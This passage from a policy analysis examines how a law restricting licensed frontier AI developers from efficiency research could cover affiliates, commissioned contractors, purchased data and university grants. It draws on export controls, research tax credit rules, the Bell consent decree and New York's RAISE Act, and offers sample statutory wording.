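Export controls restrict American sales to foreign companies on U.S. government lists. These restrictions used not to cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries, and some companies formed affiliates to keep trading under other names, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security responded with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties hold 50% or more. The bureau modelled this test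 on the Treasury's long-standing approach to sanctions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that date unless the bureau acts again, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the delay to the trade truce with China, in which Beijing suspended its limits on exports of rare earth minerals in return. The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether the test works.

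The test adds together the stakes of all listed owners. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of a foreign firm together reach the 50% threshold. If several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest set applies, even when it comes from the smaller owner (Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026)).

The test also applies down a chain of companies. If a listed company owns half of A, and A owns half of B, the rule covers A, so A's whole share of B counts and the rule covers B too, even though the listed company's economic interest in B is only a quarter. If the listed company owned only 49% of A, the rule would cover neither A nor B, even if A owned all of B.

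A drafter who copied the Affiliates Rule into a research rule would have to change it in two places. It covers only foreign companies, so a domestic laboratory would be exempt. It also covers only companies that the listed company owns. If an unlicensed holding company owned both Tarnwell and a research laboratory, the rule would not cover the laboratory, but a common-control test would.

### Minority stakes and partnerships

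In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. That stake is one percentage point short of meeting an ownership test by value, and it doesn't count toward a test by votes. A control test would cover Scale only if a regulator could show that Meta controls it in some other way. A licensed developer might want research from a company like Scale because better training data is one way to get more capability out of each FLOP.

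Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and new share issues since then have probably reduced that. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. According to court filings from early 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no votes and no board seat. Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, also has a minority stake.

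| Company to test | Common control with the licence holder | 50% ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign laboratory that the licence holder owns outright | Yes | Yes |
| Sister laboratory under an unlicensed parent | Yes | No |
| Joint venture of two licensed developers, half each | Depends on how the law defines control | Yes |
| Scale AI, with Meta as licence holder | Probably not | No, by one point |
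| OpenAI, with Microsoft as licence holder | Probably not | No |
| Anthropic, with Google or Amazon as licence holder | Probably not | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic would need their own licences, so for them the question is mostly whether their investors count as part of the licensed developer. A cloud company that stayed below the size threshold could study efficiency methods freely and build them into the service it rents to its licensed partner. Anthropic's engineers already work with Amazon's chip division on software for Amazon's AI chips, and some of that work makes training cheaper.

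Widening the perimeter to every company the licence holder *influences*, using a standard like the British one, would create duties that the licence holder can't carry out. It can't stop research at a company it doesn't control, and Meta, for example, has no votes with which to stop Scale. And if companies with a common influencer counted as affiliates, as companies with a common controller do, Google's stake would make Anthropic an affiliate of every start-up in which Google holds a similar share. Start-ups would then have good reason to refuse money from licensed developers, and the rule would come close to the ban on everyone that it was meant to avoid.

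It seems better not to count these companies as part of the licensed developer, and to restrict what the licence holder does with them instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a similar approach to chips in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an export licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computation to companies based in China and other restricted countries, or to affiliates whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule also covers customers who train models for those companies, even if no shareholding links them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the law presumes that the chip supplier knows of a forbidden use.

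A regulator would also need to know which companies the developer holds stakes in. From January 2027, Illinois requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them. A privately held developer must name everyone with 5% or more, and a listed one only those with 50% or more. The statement doesn't have to list the companies a developer has stakes in, so Meta's filing would not have to mention Scale.

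### Sample wording

The text below combines the Iran sanctions' definition of ownership and control with banking law's 25% figure, which it turns into a presumption. The 10% figure for linked companies is a placeholder. Lowering it would create more paperwork, and raising it would leave out stakes like Google's in Anthropic.

1. "Licensed developer" means a person that holds, or must hold, a licence under this Act, and every affiliate of that person, wherever established.
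2. "Affiliate" means an entity that directly or indirectly controls the licence holder, is under its control, or is under common control with it.
3. A person controls an entity if that person:
   - holds 50 per cent or more of its equity, by votes or by value;
   - may appoint a majority of its board; or
   - otherwise directs its policies, personnel or research, by contract or by any other means.
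4. A person with 25 per cent or more of any class of voting shares controls the entity unless that person proves otherwise to the regulator.
5. Persons who act in concert count as one person, and the regulator shall add their holdings together.
6. The licence holder shall ensure that no affiliate does anything that this Act forbids the licence holder to do, and is liable if an affiliate does so.
7. "Linked company" means an entity, other than an affiliate, in which the licensed developer holds 10 per cent or more of the equity by value. The licence holder shall report its linked companies every quarter. It shall not direct a linked company's efficiency research, supply computation for it, or obtain its unpublished results.
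8. In calculating research spending, the regulator shall include payments to others for research and exclude payments between affiliates.

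## Covering research that a developer commissions

Ownership tests cover a licensed developer's subsidiaries and sister companies, but not independent contractors. The law therefore also needs an attribution test, which determines when someone else's work counts as the developer's. This test would cover work that Tarnwell, the fictional developer in the earlier examples, orders from an unrelated firm.

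Such a test can depend on any of four facts about a contract:

- who ordered the research
- who bears the cost if it fails
- who holds rights in the result
- who directs the people doing the work

The answers often point to different companies. A developer can pay for research that it doesn't direct, or own a result without having paid for the failures that came before it. American tax law has dealt with such cases for decades, because the government gives a tax credit for research and has to decide which company gets it when one pays another to do the work.

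### The research tax credit

Congress created the research tax credit in 1981. A company can claim 20% of its qualifying research spending above a base amount (Chodorow and Ledgerwood, 2017, *An Economic Evaluation of Funding for Research Tax Credits*). The credit is now in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, and Treasury regulations set out when contract research counts for the company that pays for it and when it counts for the company that does it.

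The payer's side is in IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, the text of regulation 1.41-2. A company may count 65% of what it pays an outside firm for research if their agreement meets three conditions:

1. The parties made the agreement before the research took place.
2. The firm does the research on the company's behalf, which means that the company has a right to the results. The right need not be exclusive.
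3. The company has to pay even if the research fails.

If payment depends on success, the company is buying a product or result, and the payment doesn't count as research spending. If only part of the price depends on success, the rest still counts.

Regulation 1.41-4A(d), in eCFR's *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986*, covers the contractor's side. Despite that heading, The Tax Adviser treats its two standards, on risk and on rights, as current law. A contractor can't claim the credit for research that someone else funds. If it keeps no substantial rights in the results, the law treats the customer as having funded all of it. A right that the contractor must pay to use doesn't count as substantial, and neither does the experience its staff gain. If the contractor keeps substantial rights, it subtracts the customer's guaranteed payments from its research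 expenses and claims the credit on the rest.

In the regulation's example, a contractor spends $150 on a project, of which $126 would qualify for the credit, and the customer guarantees $120. Subtracting the $120 from the $126 leaves $6 that the contractor can count toward the credit. A contractor that can document all its costs may instead spread the payment over the whole $150, which raises that amount to $25.20. If $20 of the $120 had depended on success, the amount under this second method would have been $42.

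Tax Notes reports that practitioners call the two provisions "mirror image" rules, but they leave a gap. When payment depends on success and the contractor gives up all substantial rights, neither company may claim the credit. In tax, the only harm is that the companies lose some money. A research ban that copied both rules would have the same gap. A developer could order a method, pay on delivery and own it outright, and the law would not count the research as the developer's.

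A company that wants a tax credit tries to show that the research was its own and that it bore the risk, but a licensed developer under a ban would try to show the opposite. It could choose contract terms that support its case.

### Two contracts

Tarnwell wants a training method that needs at least 25% less computation. It approaches Pellam, an invented ten-person firm that has no licence and shares no shareholders with Tarnwell. The experiments will cost Pellam $8 million.

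Under a **cost-plus contract**, Tarnwell reimburses the $8 million and pays a fixed fee of $2 million, whatever the outcome. Tarnwell owns the results, and Pellam may not use them without a licence. Tarnwell's researchers approve each batch of experiments.

**Success-fee contract.** Tarnwell pays $1 million on signing and another $12 million if the method passes a joint test. Pellam raises the other $7 million for the research from investors and chooses its own experiments. It keeps the method and gives Tarnwell a permanent, non-exclusive technology licence.

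The cost-plus contract meets all three conditions for the payer. Assuming the work qualifies, Tarnwell counts 65% of $10 million, or $6.5 million, and Pellam counts nothing because it has no rights. The IRS also concluded in a memorandum that customers who reimbursed a company's costs regardless of outcome had funded its research.

Under the success-fee contract, only the $1 million counts as payment for research, so Tarnwell's figure falls to $650,000. Pellam subtracts $1 million from its $8 million and treats the remaining $7 million as its own. In a memorandum on a contract with a down payment and milestones, the IRS likewise treated the down payment as funding, but the treatment of the milestone payments depended on whether the contractor kept substantial rights.

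| Fact | Cost-plus contract | Success-fee contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the research | Tarnwell | Tarnwell |
| Who pays if it fails | Tarnwell | Pellam, except for $1 million |
| Who has rights in the result | Tarnwell | Both |
| Who directs the staff | Tarnwell | Pellam |
| Tarnwell's payment for research under tax law, before the 65% rule | $10 million | $1 million |

Switching from one contract to the other need not raise Tarnwell's average cost. If the experiments succeed with probability *p*, the success-fee contract costs it 1 + 12*p* million dollars on average, which equals $10 million when *p* is 0.75. Pellam's average profit is then also unchanged at $2 million, but it loses $7 million if the experiments fail. A firm of ten people may not be able to find investors willing to take that risk, but a larger contractor with many projects could.

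Tarnwell might instead lend Pellam the $7 million and forgive the loan if the method fails. The tax regulation handles this well because it takes account of every agreement between the two companies, not only the research contract, and a research rule should do the same.

Fixed-price contracts are harder to classify. Under guidance from the State of Indiana, auditors check these contracts, like cost-plus and time-and-materials contracts, for whether payment depends on success and whether the contractor keeps substantial rights. But what counts as success depends on what the contract promises. If Pellam promises a report on 400 experiments for $10 million, it is paid for delivering the report, even if no experiment finds a better method. If it promises a working method at the same price, it bears the risk of failure. Chodorow and Ledgerwood argue that the approach in *Geosyntec*, a tax case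 about funded research, doesn't fully assess how different contract terms divide that risk. They consulted for the taxpayer in that case, but the difficulty is real, and the companies that write the terms would exploit it.

The tax rules also divide research in proportion to money, which doesn't work for a ban. In one IRS example, two computer makers and an investment bank form a joint venture to develop a supercomputer. Each computer maker can use the results in its business, so it counts its 30% of the spending. The bank's 40% isn't counted. If Tarnwell paid 30% of the cost of a joint research project, it would still get the whole method. A ban therefore has to either cover a project or not, and it is safer to attribute the entire project to a developer that pays for any substantial part of it.

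Under the tax credit, a payment to an outsider can also count if the service would have counted when performed by the payer's own employees. A company that hires a software firm to write programs for analysing its experiments counts 65% of the price, and it counts the same share for a temporary secretary who types up research reports. Payments to an accountant who keeps the project's books don't count. A research rule with a similar provision would cover a developer that designed the experiments itself and hired outsiders only to write the code or run the jobs.

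### "Has developed" and Article VIII(4)

The European Union's AI Act uses much simpler wording. It defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that orders a model and releases it under its own name therefore has a provider's duties even if a contractor built it, and regardless of who bore the financial risk or owns the code.

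"Have efficiency research conducted" would cover both of Tarnwell's contracts. A drafter should borrow only that half of the definition, because the other half depends on putting a product on the market, and an efficiency method usually stays inside the developer's training system. The borrowed phrase also leaves some doubt about how specific an order must be. A developer that asks for 25% less computation has clearly ordered research, but one that tells a regular supplier it would welcome a more efficient method may not have.

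Article VIII(4) of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues works by listing verbs, with "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising" among them. Each covers a different role in a commissioned project:

- *Funding* covers Tarnwell's cost-plus payments and its down payment.
- *Procuring* covers the success fee, since it doesn't matter whether the buyer gets research or a result.
- *Hosting* covers a developer that lends its chips.
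- *Supervising* covers a developer whose staff direct the contractor's work.

Under Article VIII(4), a regulator would not have to work out who bore the risk. But the paragraph seldom gets in the way of lawful work, because it concerns research that is illegal for everyone. Under a developer-bound rule, Pellam's research is legal, and the same verbs could restrict lawful work. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computation, and a ban on hosting could oblige a cloud company with a licence to inspect its customers' experiments and turn away lawful ones. Article VIII(4) also forbids teaching and publishing, which would reach university courses taught by a developer's staff. A developer-bound rule would do better to cover hosting only when the developer gets something back, such as early access to the results.

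*Funding* needs a separate limit for universities, where the developer may make a gift without conditions and the researchers may keep the right to publish. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic restrictions could start with the funding and publication of research, because most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. A rule on what licensed developers may fund would be a narrow version of that first step, but Pellam could still find another source of money.

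### The Bell companies and "manufacturing"

The word *research* is vague, whichever verbs a drafter uses with it. American telephone law shows how much can depend on an undefined term.

AT&T once owned the 22 local companies that provided telephone service to 80% of Americans, and the manufacturer that supplied nearly all their equipment. The Justice Department alleged that the local companies bought from that manufacturer regardless of price or quality. AT&T settled the case in 1982 by agreeing to give up the local companies. The settlement was a court order known as a consent decree. It barred the local companies, by then called the Bell companies, from manufacturing telephone equipment, but it didn't define *manufacturing*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Telecommunications Equipment Research and Manufacturing Competition Act of 1991* (1991) describes what followed.

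In April 1985 AT&T and others complained to the Justice Department that several Bell companies were designing and developing equipment. The department took no action, so two years later AT&T went to court. The Bell companies argued that manufacturing equipment meant making it, not designing it. Judge Harold Greene, who supervised the decree, ruled in December 1987 that the decree's ban on manufacturing covered design and development, including the design of software integral to the equipment. A federal appeals court upheld his ruling in February 1990, nearly five years after the first complaint.

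Both courts relied on the purpose of the decree. They found that much of AT&T's anticompetitive conduct had taken place during design and development, and the appeals court found that the parties' statements at the time left no doubt about their intent. The judges also saw that a company could get around a ban on fabrication alone by using its knowledge of its own network to design a unique product, paying another firm to make it, and buying it back at an inflated price.

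In 1988 Ameritech, one of the Bell companies, sought permission to fund equipment firms in return for royalties, leaving design, development and manufacturing "exclusively" to the funded firms, according to *U.S. v. Western*. The decree barred the Bell companies from manufacturing, including through an "affiliated enterprise", and the judges had to decide whether a firm could become one merely by taking Ameritech's money under such a contract. They were still divided when they decided the case in December 1993, five years after the request (*United States of America v. Western Electric Company, Inc., et al*, D.C. Circuit, 1993).

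Congress dealt with both disputes in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Under section 273 of Title 47 (official text on GovInfo), a Bell company could manufacture equipment once the federal regulator had authorised it to offer long-distance service. Before then, it could collaborate closely with manufacturers on design and development, do "research activities related to manufacturing" and make royalty agreements. The Act gives *manufacturing* the meaning it had under the consent decree, which didn't define it, so readers have to rely on the court rulings. Those rulings barred a Bell company from developing a product by itself. Congress allowed it to do research but didn't specify where research ends and development begins.

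If a law forbids licensed developers to do "research", a developer could call its experiments engineering, testing or product development and argue that the ban does not cover them. The Bell companies lost a similar argument, but they had agreed to a settlement whose purpose was on record. A developer facing a fine or the loss of its licence might persuade a court to read an unclear prohibition narrowly. The law could reduce this risk by stating the rule's purpose and naming the activities it covers, from designing an experiment to analysing the results.

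Even a clearer term would leave a regulator with a lot of work. In the three years after the Bell companies separated from AT&T, they requested about 160 waivers of the decree's limits on their business, more than the court had expected. The companies formed only seven regional groups, about as many as there are frontier AI developers in the United States.

### Purchased data and training environments

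A licensed developer can also benefit from efficiency research by buying products that incorporate it. The two most important are synthetic data, which one AI system generates to train another, and training environments, which are simulated, automatically scored tasks that a model practises on during reinforcement learning. Better data or tasks can make a model more capable without more computation in the training run itself.

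The AI Futures Project proposes a ban on buying AI-generated data. The ban is meant to cover both products, since a supplier could also have a model attempt tasks, grade the attempts and sell the best ones. A company could get similar material from its own customers, so the group would also have companies agree not to train on customer data or on other data they keep from serving customers. It thinks whistleblower protections and interviews might be enough to check how companies use their computing power if penalties are harsh, but it would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the company.

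The purchase ban is easy to state but a poor fit for a rule about research. It would stop Tarnwell from buying a machine translation of a million public-domain books, which involves no new method. But it would allow Tarnwell to buy environments that human programmers wrote, even if the seller had trained 60 small models to learn which environments improve a model most per FLOP. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a supplier of human writing may use AI to clean or sort it.

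It may be better to treat the computation that the developer is buying separately from the research. Suppose Tarnwell trains at a cap of 10^24 FLOP on data that took its supplier 5 × 10^23 FLOP to generate. The model has then benefited from 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the obvious remedy is to count the supplier's computation towards the cap. If the supplier trained the 60 small models to fill Tarnwell's order, that training was contract research, even though the contract mentions only data. The same problem arises in tax law. An article on Mondaq discusses contracts in which the customer orders a product and the supplier has to do research to make it, and notes that Congress never explained how far the rule on funded research applies to them.

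That leaves data and environments that a supplier develops for the whole market. If Tarnwell is one of 30 customers and asked for nothing special, it didn't commission the research in any ordinary sense, so an attribution test should probably not cover the purchase. This is a large exception, because a supplier whose biggest customers are all licensed developers has a strong incentive to do the research that those developers aren't allowed to do.

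### A customer's research with the developer's model

Tarnwell sells access to its best model. Pellam, under only the standard terms of service, uses the model to propose changes to a training procedure, write the code and analyse the results, and finds a method that saves 30%. Tarnwell didn't order the research, didn't direct anyone doing it, has no right to the method, and received money from Pellam rather than paying it. None of these four facts makes the research Tarnwell's, even though its model may have done most of the work.

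The AI Futures Project's proposals could make such cases more common. Reserving a minimum share of computation for outside customers would leave more for people who study efficiency. Under the nine-month delay on AI-assisted research, the public would probably have each new model before the company's own researchers could use it. If the delay bound only the company, Pellam would for a time have a better research assistant than Tarnwell's staff.

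A legislature could require licensed developers to block efficiency research by their customers. The auditors in the AI Futures Project's proposal would already have to judge whether a model's activity counts as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with some practice. Scher and colleagues note that many companies already monitor their models for misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but say it is unclear how thorough this monitoring is. Efficiency research would be harder to recognise than such attempts, since a student's coursework and a start-up's experiments can involve the same code. Blocking it would also take away the freedom that an actor rule is supposed to leave to outsiders, because Pellam could not use Tarnwell's model for research that Pellam may lawfully do.

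A narrower rule would leave ordinary customers alone and attribute research to Tarnwell only if Tarnwell gives or receives something beyond a normal sale. Tarnwell might give Pellam $3 million of free model use in exchange for an early look at the results. The tax regulation counts the market value of property as well as payments, and a research rule could count free computation and model access in the same way. Tarnwell would then be treated as having paid $3 million towards the research. The rule should also cover engineers whom Tarnwell lends to a customer and any use Tarnwell makes of the customer's records. For example, Tarnwell's logs may contain the code for Pellam's method, because Tarnwell's model wrote it.

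### Sample wording

Under the text below, any one of the four facts is enough for the rule to apply, because a rule requiring all four would miss the success-fee contract. The exception for ordinary sales is meant to keep cloud customers and users of the developer's model out of the rule.

1. A licensed developer shall not conduct efficiency research, or have another person conduct it.
2. A licensed developer has research conducted if, directly or indirectly and under any agreement or understanding, it:
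   - requests the research, or specifies a result that requires it;
   - bears a substantial part of the cost, in money, computation, model access or staff;
   - acquires a right to unpublished results before the research is complete; or
   - directs the people who do the research.
3. "Efficiency research" means designing, running or analysing experiments to reduce the computation needed to train a general-purpose AI model to a given capability. It includes writing software for such experiments, and comparing trained models in order to select training data or environments.
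4. Paragraph 2 applies whether the developer pays for work, for a product or for a result, and whether or not payment depends on success.
5. The sale of computation or model access on ordinary commercial terms does not fall under paragraph 2, unless the developer obtains the customer's unpublished results or uses records of the customer's work.
6. A supplier of training data or environments shall tell the developer how much computation it used to make them, and whether it trained models to select them. The regulator shall count that computation towards the developer's compute cap.

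Paragraph 4 closes the gap that the tax rules would leave, but only for results that the developer asked for. Suppose Tarnwell bought a method from Pellam last year for $12 million. Pellam now knows what Tarnwell wants and roughly what it will pay, so it can do the next project with its investors' money and offer Tarnwell the finished method. Tarnwell would have made no request or agreement, and would get its rights only after the research was complete. The law could presume an understanding between companies that have done such business in the past two years, but this would also catch inventors who acted on their own. Otherwise the law would have to restrict the purchase of finished methods, as the American CHIPS Act restricts some joint research and technology licensing by chip makers that take its subsidies.

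A public prize is an easier case. If Tarnwell offers $12 million to anyone who cuts training computation by 25%, paragraph 2 applies because the company has specified a result, even though it doesn't know who will do the research. If its chief scientist merely tells a conference which problems the company would most like to see solved, paragraph 2 probably doesn't apply, and extending it that far would be hard without restricting ordinary scientific discussion.

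The exception in paragraph 5 depends on what counts as ordinary commercial terms. Large buyers of computation negotiate their prices, so a 40% discount for a promising start-up could be a normal sale or a disguised research grant. A regulator could compare it with the discounts given to customers of similar size that do no AI research, but there may be few such customers.

Paragraph 2 may also cover too much. Chip makers often work with their largest customers to improve the software that runs on their chips, and the improvements make training cheaper for everyone who uses those chips. If Tarnwell reports a slow operation and the chip maker runs experiments to fix it, Tarnwell has requested efficiency research. An exemption for repairing faults would allow this, but it would also give developers a reason to describe every inefficiency as a fault.

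## Covering grants to universities

When a developer orders research from a company, a contract usually shows who asked for what. Support for a university is harder to classify because much of it comes with only a short letter, and the professor who receives it may have planned to do the research anyway. The tax tests of financial risk and substantial rights don't settle the classification, because a donor loses its money if the research fails, as a customer would, but gets no rights in the results.

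The sample wording for commissioned research would cover much of the support that developers give universities. Under that wording, a developer requests research when it invites professors to propose faster training methods, and bears a substantial part of the cost when it pays for a third of a project, even if it calls the payment a gift. A legislature that doesn't want to cover universities therefore has to write an exception. The exception needs limits, because a university can do contract research just as a start-up can.

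### What the developer gets for its money

| Kind of support | What the developer provides | What it usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | Money, under a short letter | No rights, but some influence over topics if it invites proposals |
| Sponsored research agreement | Money, under a signed contract with a work plan | Reports, a look at papers before publication, often the first chance to license inventions |
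| Fellowship | A student's fees and living costs | Contact with people it may later hire |
| Compute or model credits | Use of its chips or models | New users of its products, and possibly records of the work |
| Consortium membership | A yearly fee, pooled with other members' fees | Meetings, early news of results, sometimes a shared licence |
| Staff with two posts | Part of a salary | An employee who knows the university's unpublished work |

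*The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) explains how Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, chooses between gifts and grants. The funder makes a gift by simple letter. A grant needs an agreement signed by both parties, with terms on matters such as intellectual property and indemnification. Schmidt Sciences finds that gifts are easier to adapt and involve less paperwork.

Amazon, which trains its own models and rents out chips, also prefers to fund university research through gifts. In a spring 2025 call for proposals, it offered one-time unrestricted gifts averaging no more than $80,000 in cash and $40,000 in cloud credits (Amazon Science, 2025). By the autumn, the credits could reach $250,000 in some research areas (University of Central Florida, *Call for proposals*, 2025). Amazon keeps no intellectual property rights and encourages recipients to publish their results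 and release their code (University at Albany, *Amazon Science*).

Amazon chooses the topics, even if those terms look harmless. Two of the spring 2026 topics concerned Trainium, Amazon's own chip for training AI. One was faster post-training, and the other was kernels, the small programs that carry out arithmetic on a chip. Faster post-training could well be efficiency research. A better kernel often does the same arithmetic in less time, so it may fall outside a definition that counts FLOP, although Barnett's catalogue includes such methods.

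A regulator might also have trouble finding the money. The University of Washington tells faculty to take these awards through its gift office and skip the form for sponsored projects, and it asks departments to put the money in an existing gift fund and label it there (*Amazon Research Awards*, 2026). A list of sponsored projects would therefore omit the awards. Yet Amazon assigns a research contact to each project it funds, according to CTTC's *Amazon Research Awards*, so the company may hear about results before publication.

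The credits may matter more than the cash. If an hour on an H100 costs $4, $40,000 of credits buys 10,000 hours, enough for 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP at full speed, which is far more than most of the academic methods in Barnett's catalogue used. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, runs a separate credit programme for academics, which limits students to $5,000 and sets no limit for faculty.

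Google attaches more conditions when it asks for something specific. Under Google's 2026 guide for academic applicants, an unrestricted gift carries no legal requirements, and the applicant's plan for sharing results is only a statement of intent. If an award requires a particular product or method, the recipient must release the resulting software and models openly, unless the two sides agree otherwise. The 2026 calls cover only quantum computing (Research Connect's *Two Calls Launched Under the Google Academic Research Awards for 2026*). Google's charitable arm, Google.org, still funds AI research and requires recipients to put code and inventions under an open licence within three months of creating them, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*.

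Google can also learn about research before it pays for any. In its application terms, it warns applicants that it may be working on similar ideas and tells them to leave out anything confidential. Applicants also promise not to bring claims against Google based on what they submitted. A developer that received 300 proposals for making training faster would have a good overview of the field's unpublished ideas, even if it funded none of them.

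Universities sometimes refuse a funder's terms. In spring 2026, University of California campuses could not apply to two Google.org calls because the university could not accept the conditions, according to Warner (2026), who manages sponsored projects at the Irvine campus. Google then changed its terms, and Irvine could apply to one of the calls. Warner told applicants to charge the full overhead rate of 57%, because the money would come from a for-profit company. Google's academic awards, by contrast, cannot be used for overhead. Researchers already have a reason to prefer gifts on such terms, because more of each dollar goes to research. A rule that exempted gifts would give developers a reason to prefer them too.

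Staff who work for both a developer and a university are the hardest to classify, because the developer doesn't need to pay the university anything. Amazon employs professors part-time as Amazon Scholars. MIT's *Proposal Template Attachment* (2023), a form for its Science Hub with Amazon, asks whether any participant is a Scholar, a postdoc or a PhD fellow, and who last managed them at Amazon. A regulator could ask for the same information. If a professor spends Mondays on training efficiency at Tarnwell and the rest of the week on the same subject at the university, Tarnwell also benefits from the university work.

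### The fundamental research exclusion

American export rules already distinguish open university research from research for a sponsor. They can require a licence before someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even within the United States. Without an exception for open research, a university might need permission before a foreign student could join certain projects.

The exception is section 734.8 of the export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It frees technology and software that come out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics that meets two conditions:

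- Researchers ordinarily publish results of that kind and share them broadly.
- The researchers have not accepted restrictions on the work for proprietary or national security reasons.

A private sponsor may still read a paper before publication to check that it would not compromise patent rights or inadvertently reveal proprietary information that the sponsor supplied. The patent check may delay publication only temporarily.

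Suppose Tarnwell pays a university group to study training methods and lends it some confidential code. The results stay excluded from export rules if the contract gives Tarnwell 30 days to check a draft paper for that code. If the contract requires Tarnwell's approval to publish, the results lose the exclusion, and any of a controlled kind become subject to export rules. The exclusion returns once that restriction expires or Tarnwell gives it up. The researchers can also lose the exclusion on their own, by deciding to keep their results proprietary. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, not the code Tarnwell lent.

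Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns staff that several contract terms may end the exclusion, including limits on who may take part. It adds that some reviews do not end it, so the export office has to read each agreement.

Older versions gave more weight to the institution doing the research. The text reprinted in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001) presumed that research at an accredited American university was normally fundamental. Company research qualified only to the extent that staff were free to publish without restriction or delay for proprietary reasons (Code of Federal Regulations (2013)). A June 2016 revision applied a single test to university and company research, based on the terms of the work.

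That test is useful for drafting research rules because a contract's publication clause is easier to check than a professor's motives. But the two laws have different purposes. Export controls are meant to keep technology from particular people, so there is little point in restricting a result that everyone will soon be able to read. A restriction on efficiency research is meant to slow the discovery of methods, and publishing those methods spreads them.

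### New York's exemption for universities

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amendments kept the university exemption but changed its form.

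As first passed by the legislature, New York's RAISE Act did not treat accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, moves the exemption to section 1426 and limits it to academic research on AI models by institutions in New York State. The amended text also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities. California's equivalent law has no university exemption, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

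The amendments dropped a related clause that gave a company the duties of a large developer if a university trained a frontier model and transferred all its rights to the company. The amended Act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a model or begun training one, so a company that buys a finished model from an exempt university may escape those duties. But few universities could afford to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

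If a drafter copied section 1426 into a research rule, a court would have to decide whether academic research includes a project that a developer designed and paid for, because the Act doesn't define the term. The phrase "to the extent" suggests that the exemption depends on the activity, so a university could lose it for contract work and keep it for everything else.

Universities also have political reasons to want a broad exemption. A group of technology companies and academic institutions spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the RAISE Act in late 2025, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025).

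### Four possible exceptions

A legislature could exempt every university, exempt work that researchers may freely publish, restrict only projects that give the developer early access to results or rights to them, or restrict all developer funding for groups that study efficiency. Each option would restrict some harmless work and miss some work that matters.

| Rule | A case it catches wrongly | A case it misses |
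|---|---|---|
| Exempt every university | A small gift to an independent non-profit laboratory that publishes everything | A $10 million contract for university research to Tarnwell's specification, with exclusive rights |
| Exempt work that researchers may freely publish | A project whose researchers agree with their funder to withhold a method because it looks dangerous | A large programme on Tarnwell's worst training bottleneck, published in full |
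| Restrict only early sight or rights | A 30-day review to remove confidential chip data from a paper | Fifty gifts with no conditions, all on a topic that Tarnwell chose |
| Restrict all developer money for groups that study efficiency | Travel money for a group of 20 in which one student studies optimisers | The same research, paid for by the personal foundation of Tarnwell's founder |

The publication test has the most serious problem, because an exemption for published work would favour the projects that can spread a method furthest. Suppose seven licensed developers each train at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and a method cuts the computation for a given result by 20%. If only Tarnwell has the method, its effective compute rises to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP and the other six gain nothing. If the researchers publish it, all seven can reach that level, unless the law limits what they may adopt.

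As the AI Futures Project argues, publication reduces a developer's reason to pay for research, so a developer that had to share everything would probably spend less on methods that work anywhere. Publication doesn't weaken its reason to fund research on its own products. Amazon, for example, can encourage grant recipients to release their Trainium code because the code helps sell Trainium chips.

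Restricting developers' early access to results and rights over them best fits the aim of a developer-bound rule, which is to stop licence holders from privately obtaining research they may not do themselves. The restriction would also have to cover topics the developer picks, since otherwise a programme like Amazon's could direct 50 university groups towards faster post-training. The broadest restriction would strain academic budgets the most, and it would be easy to avoid because a founder could fund the work through a foundation that is legally separate from the company.

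### When a rule followed the money

US policy on dangerous virus research is an example of a restriction that depends on who pays. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. This is one kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause halted 21 projects at first, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten of them continue. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal before funding it.

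Neither the pause nor the review bound privately funded work. In 2014 officials could only ask researchers with other sources of money to stop voluntarily. In 2022 a Boston University team combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an older strain of the COVID-19 virus. An NIH institute complained that the team had not consulted it. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself, and that the institute's money had only helped develop tools and techniques the team used.

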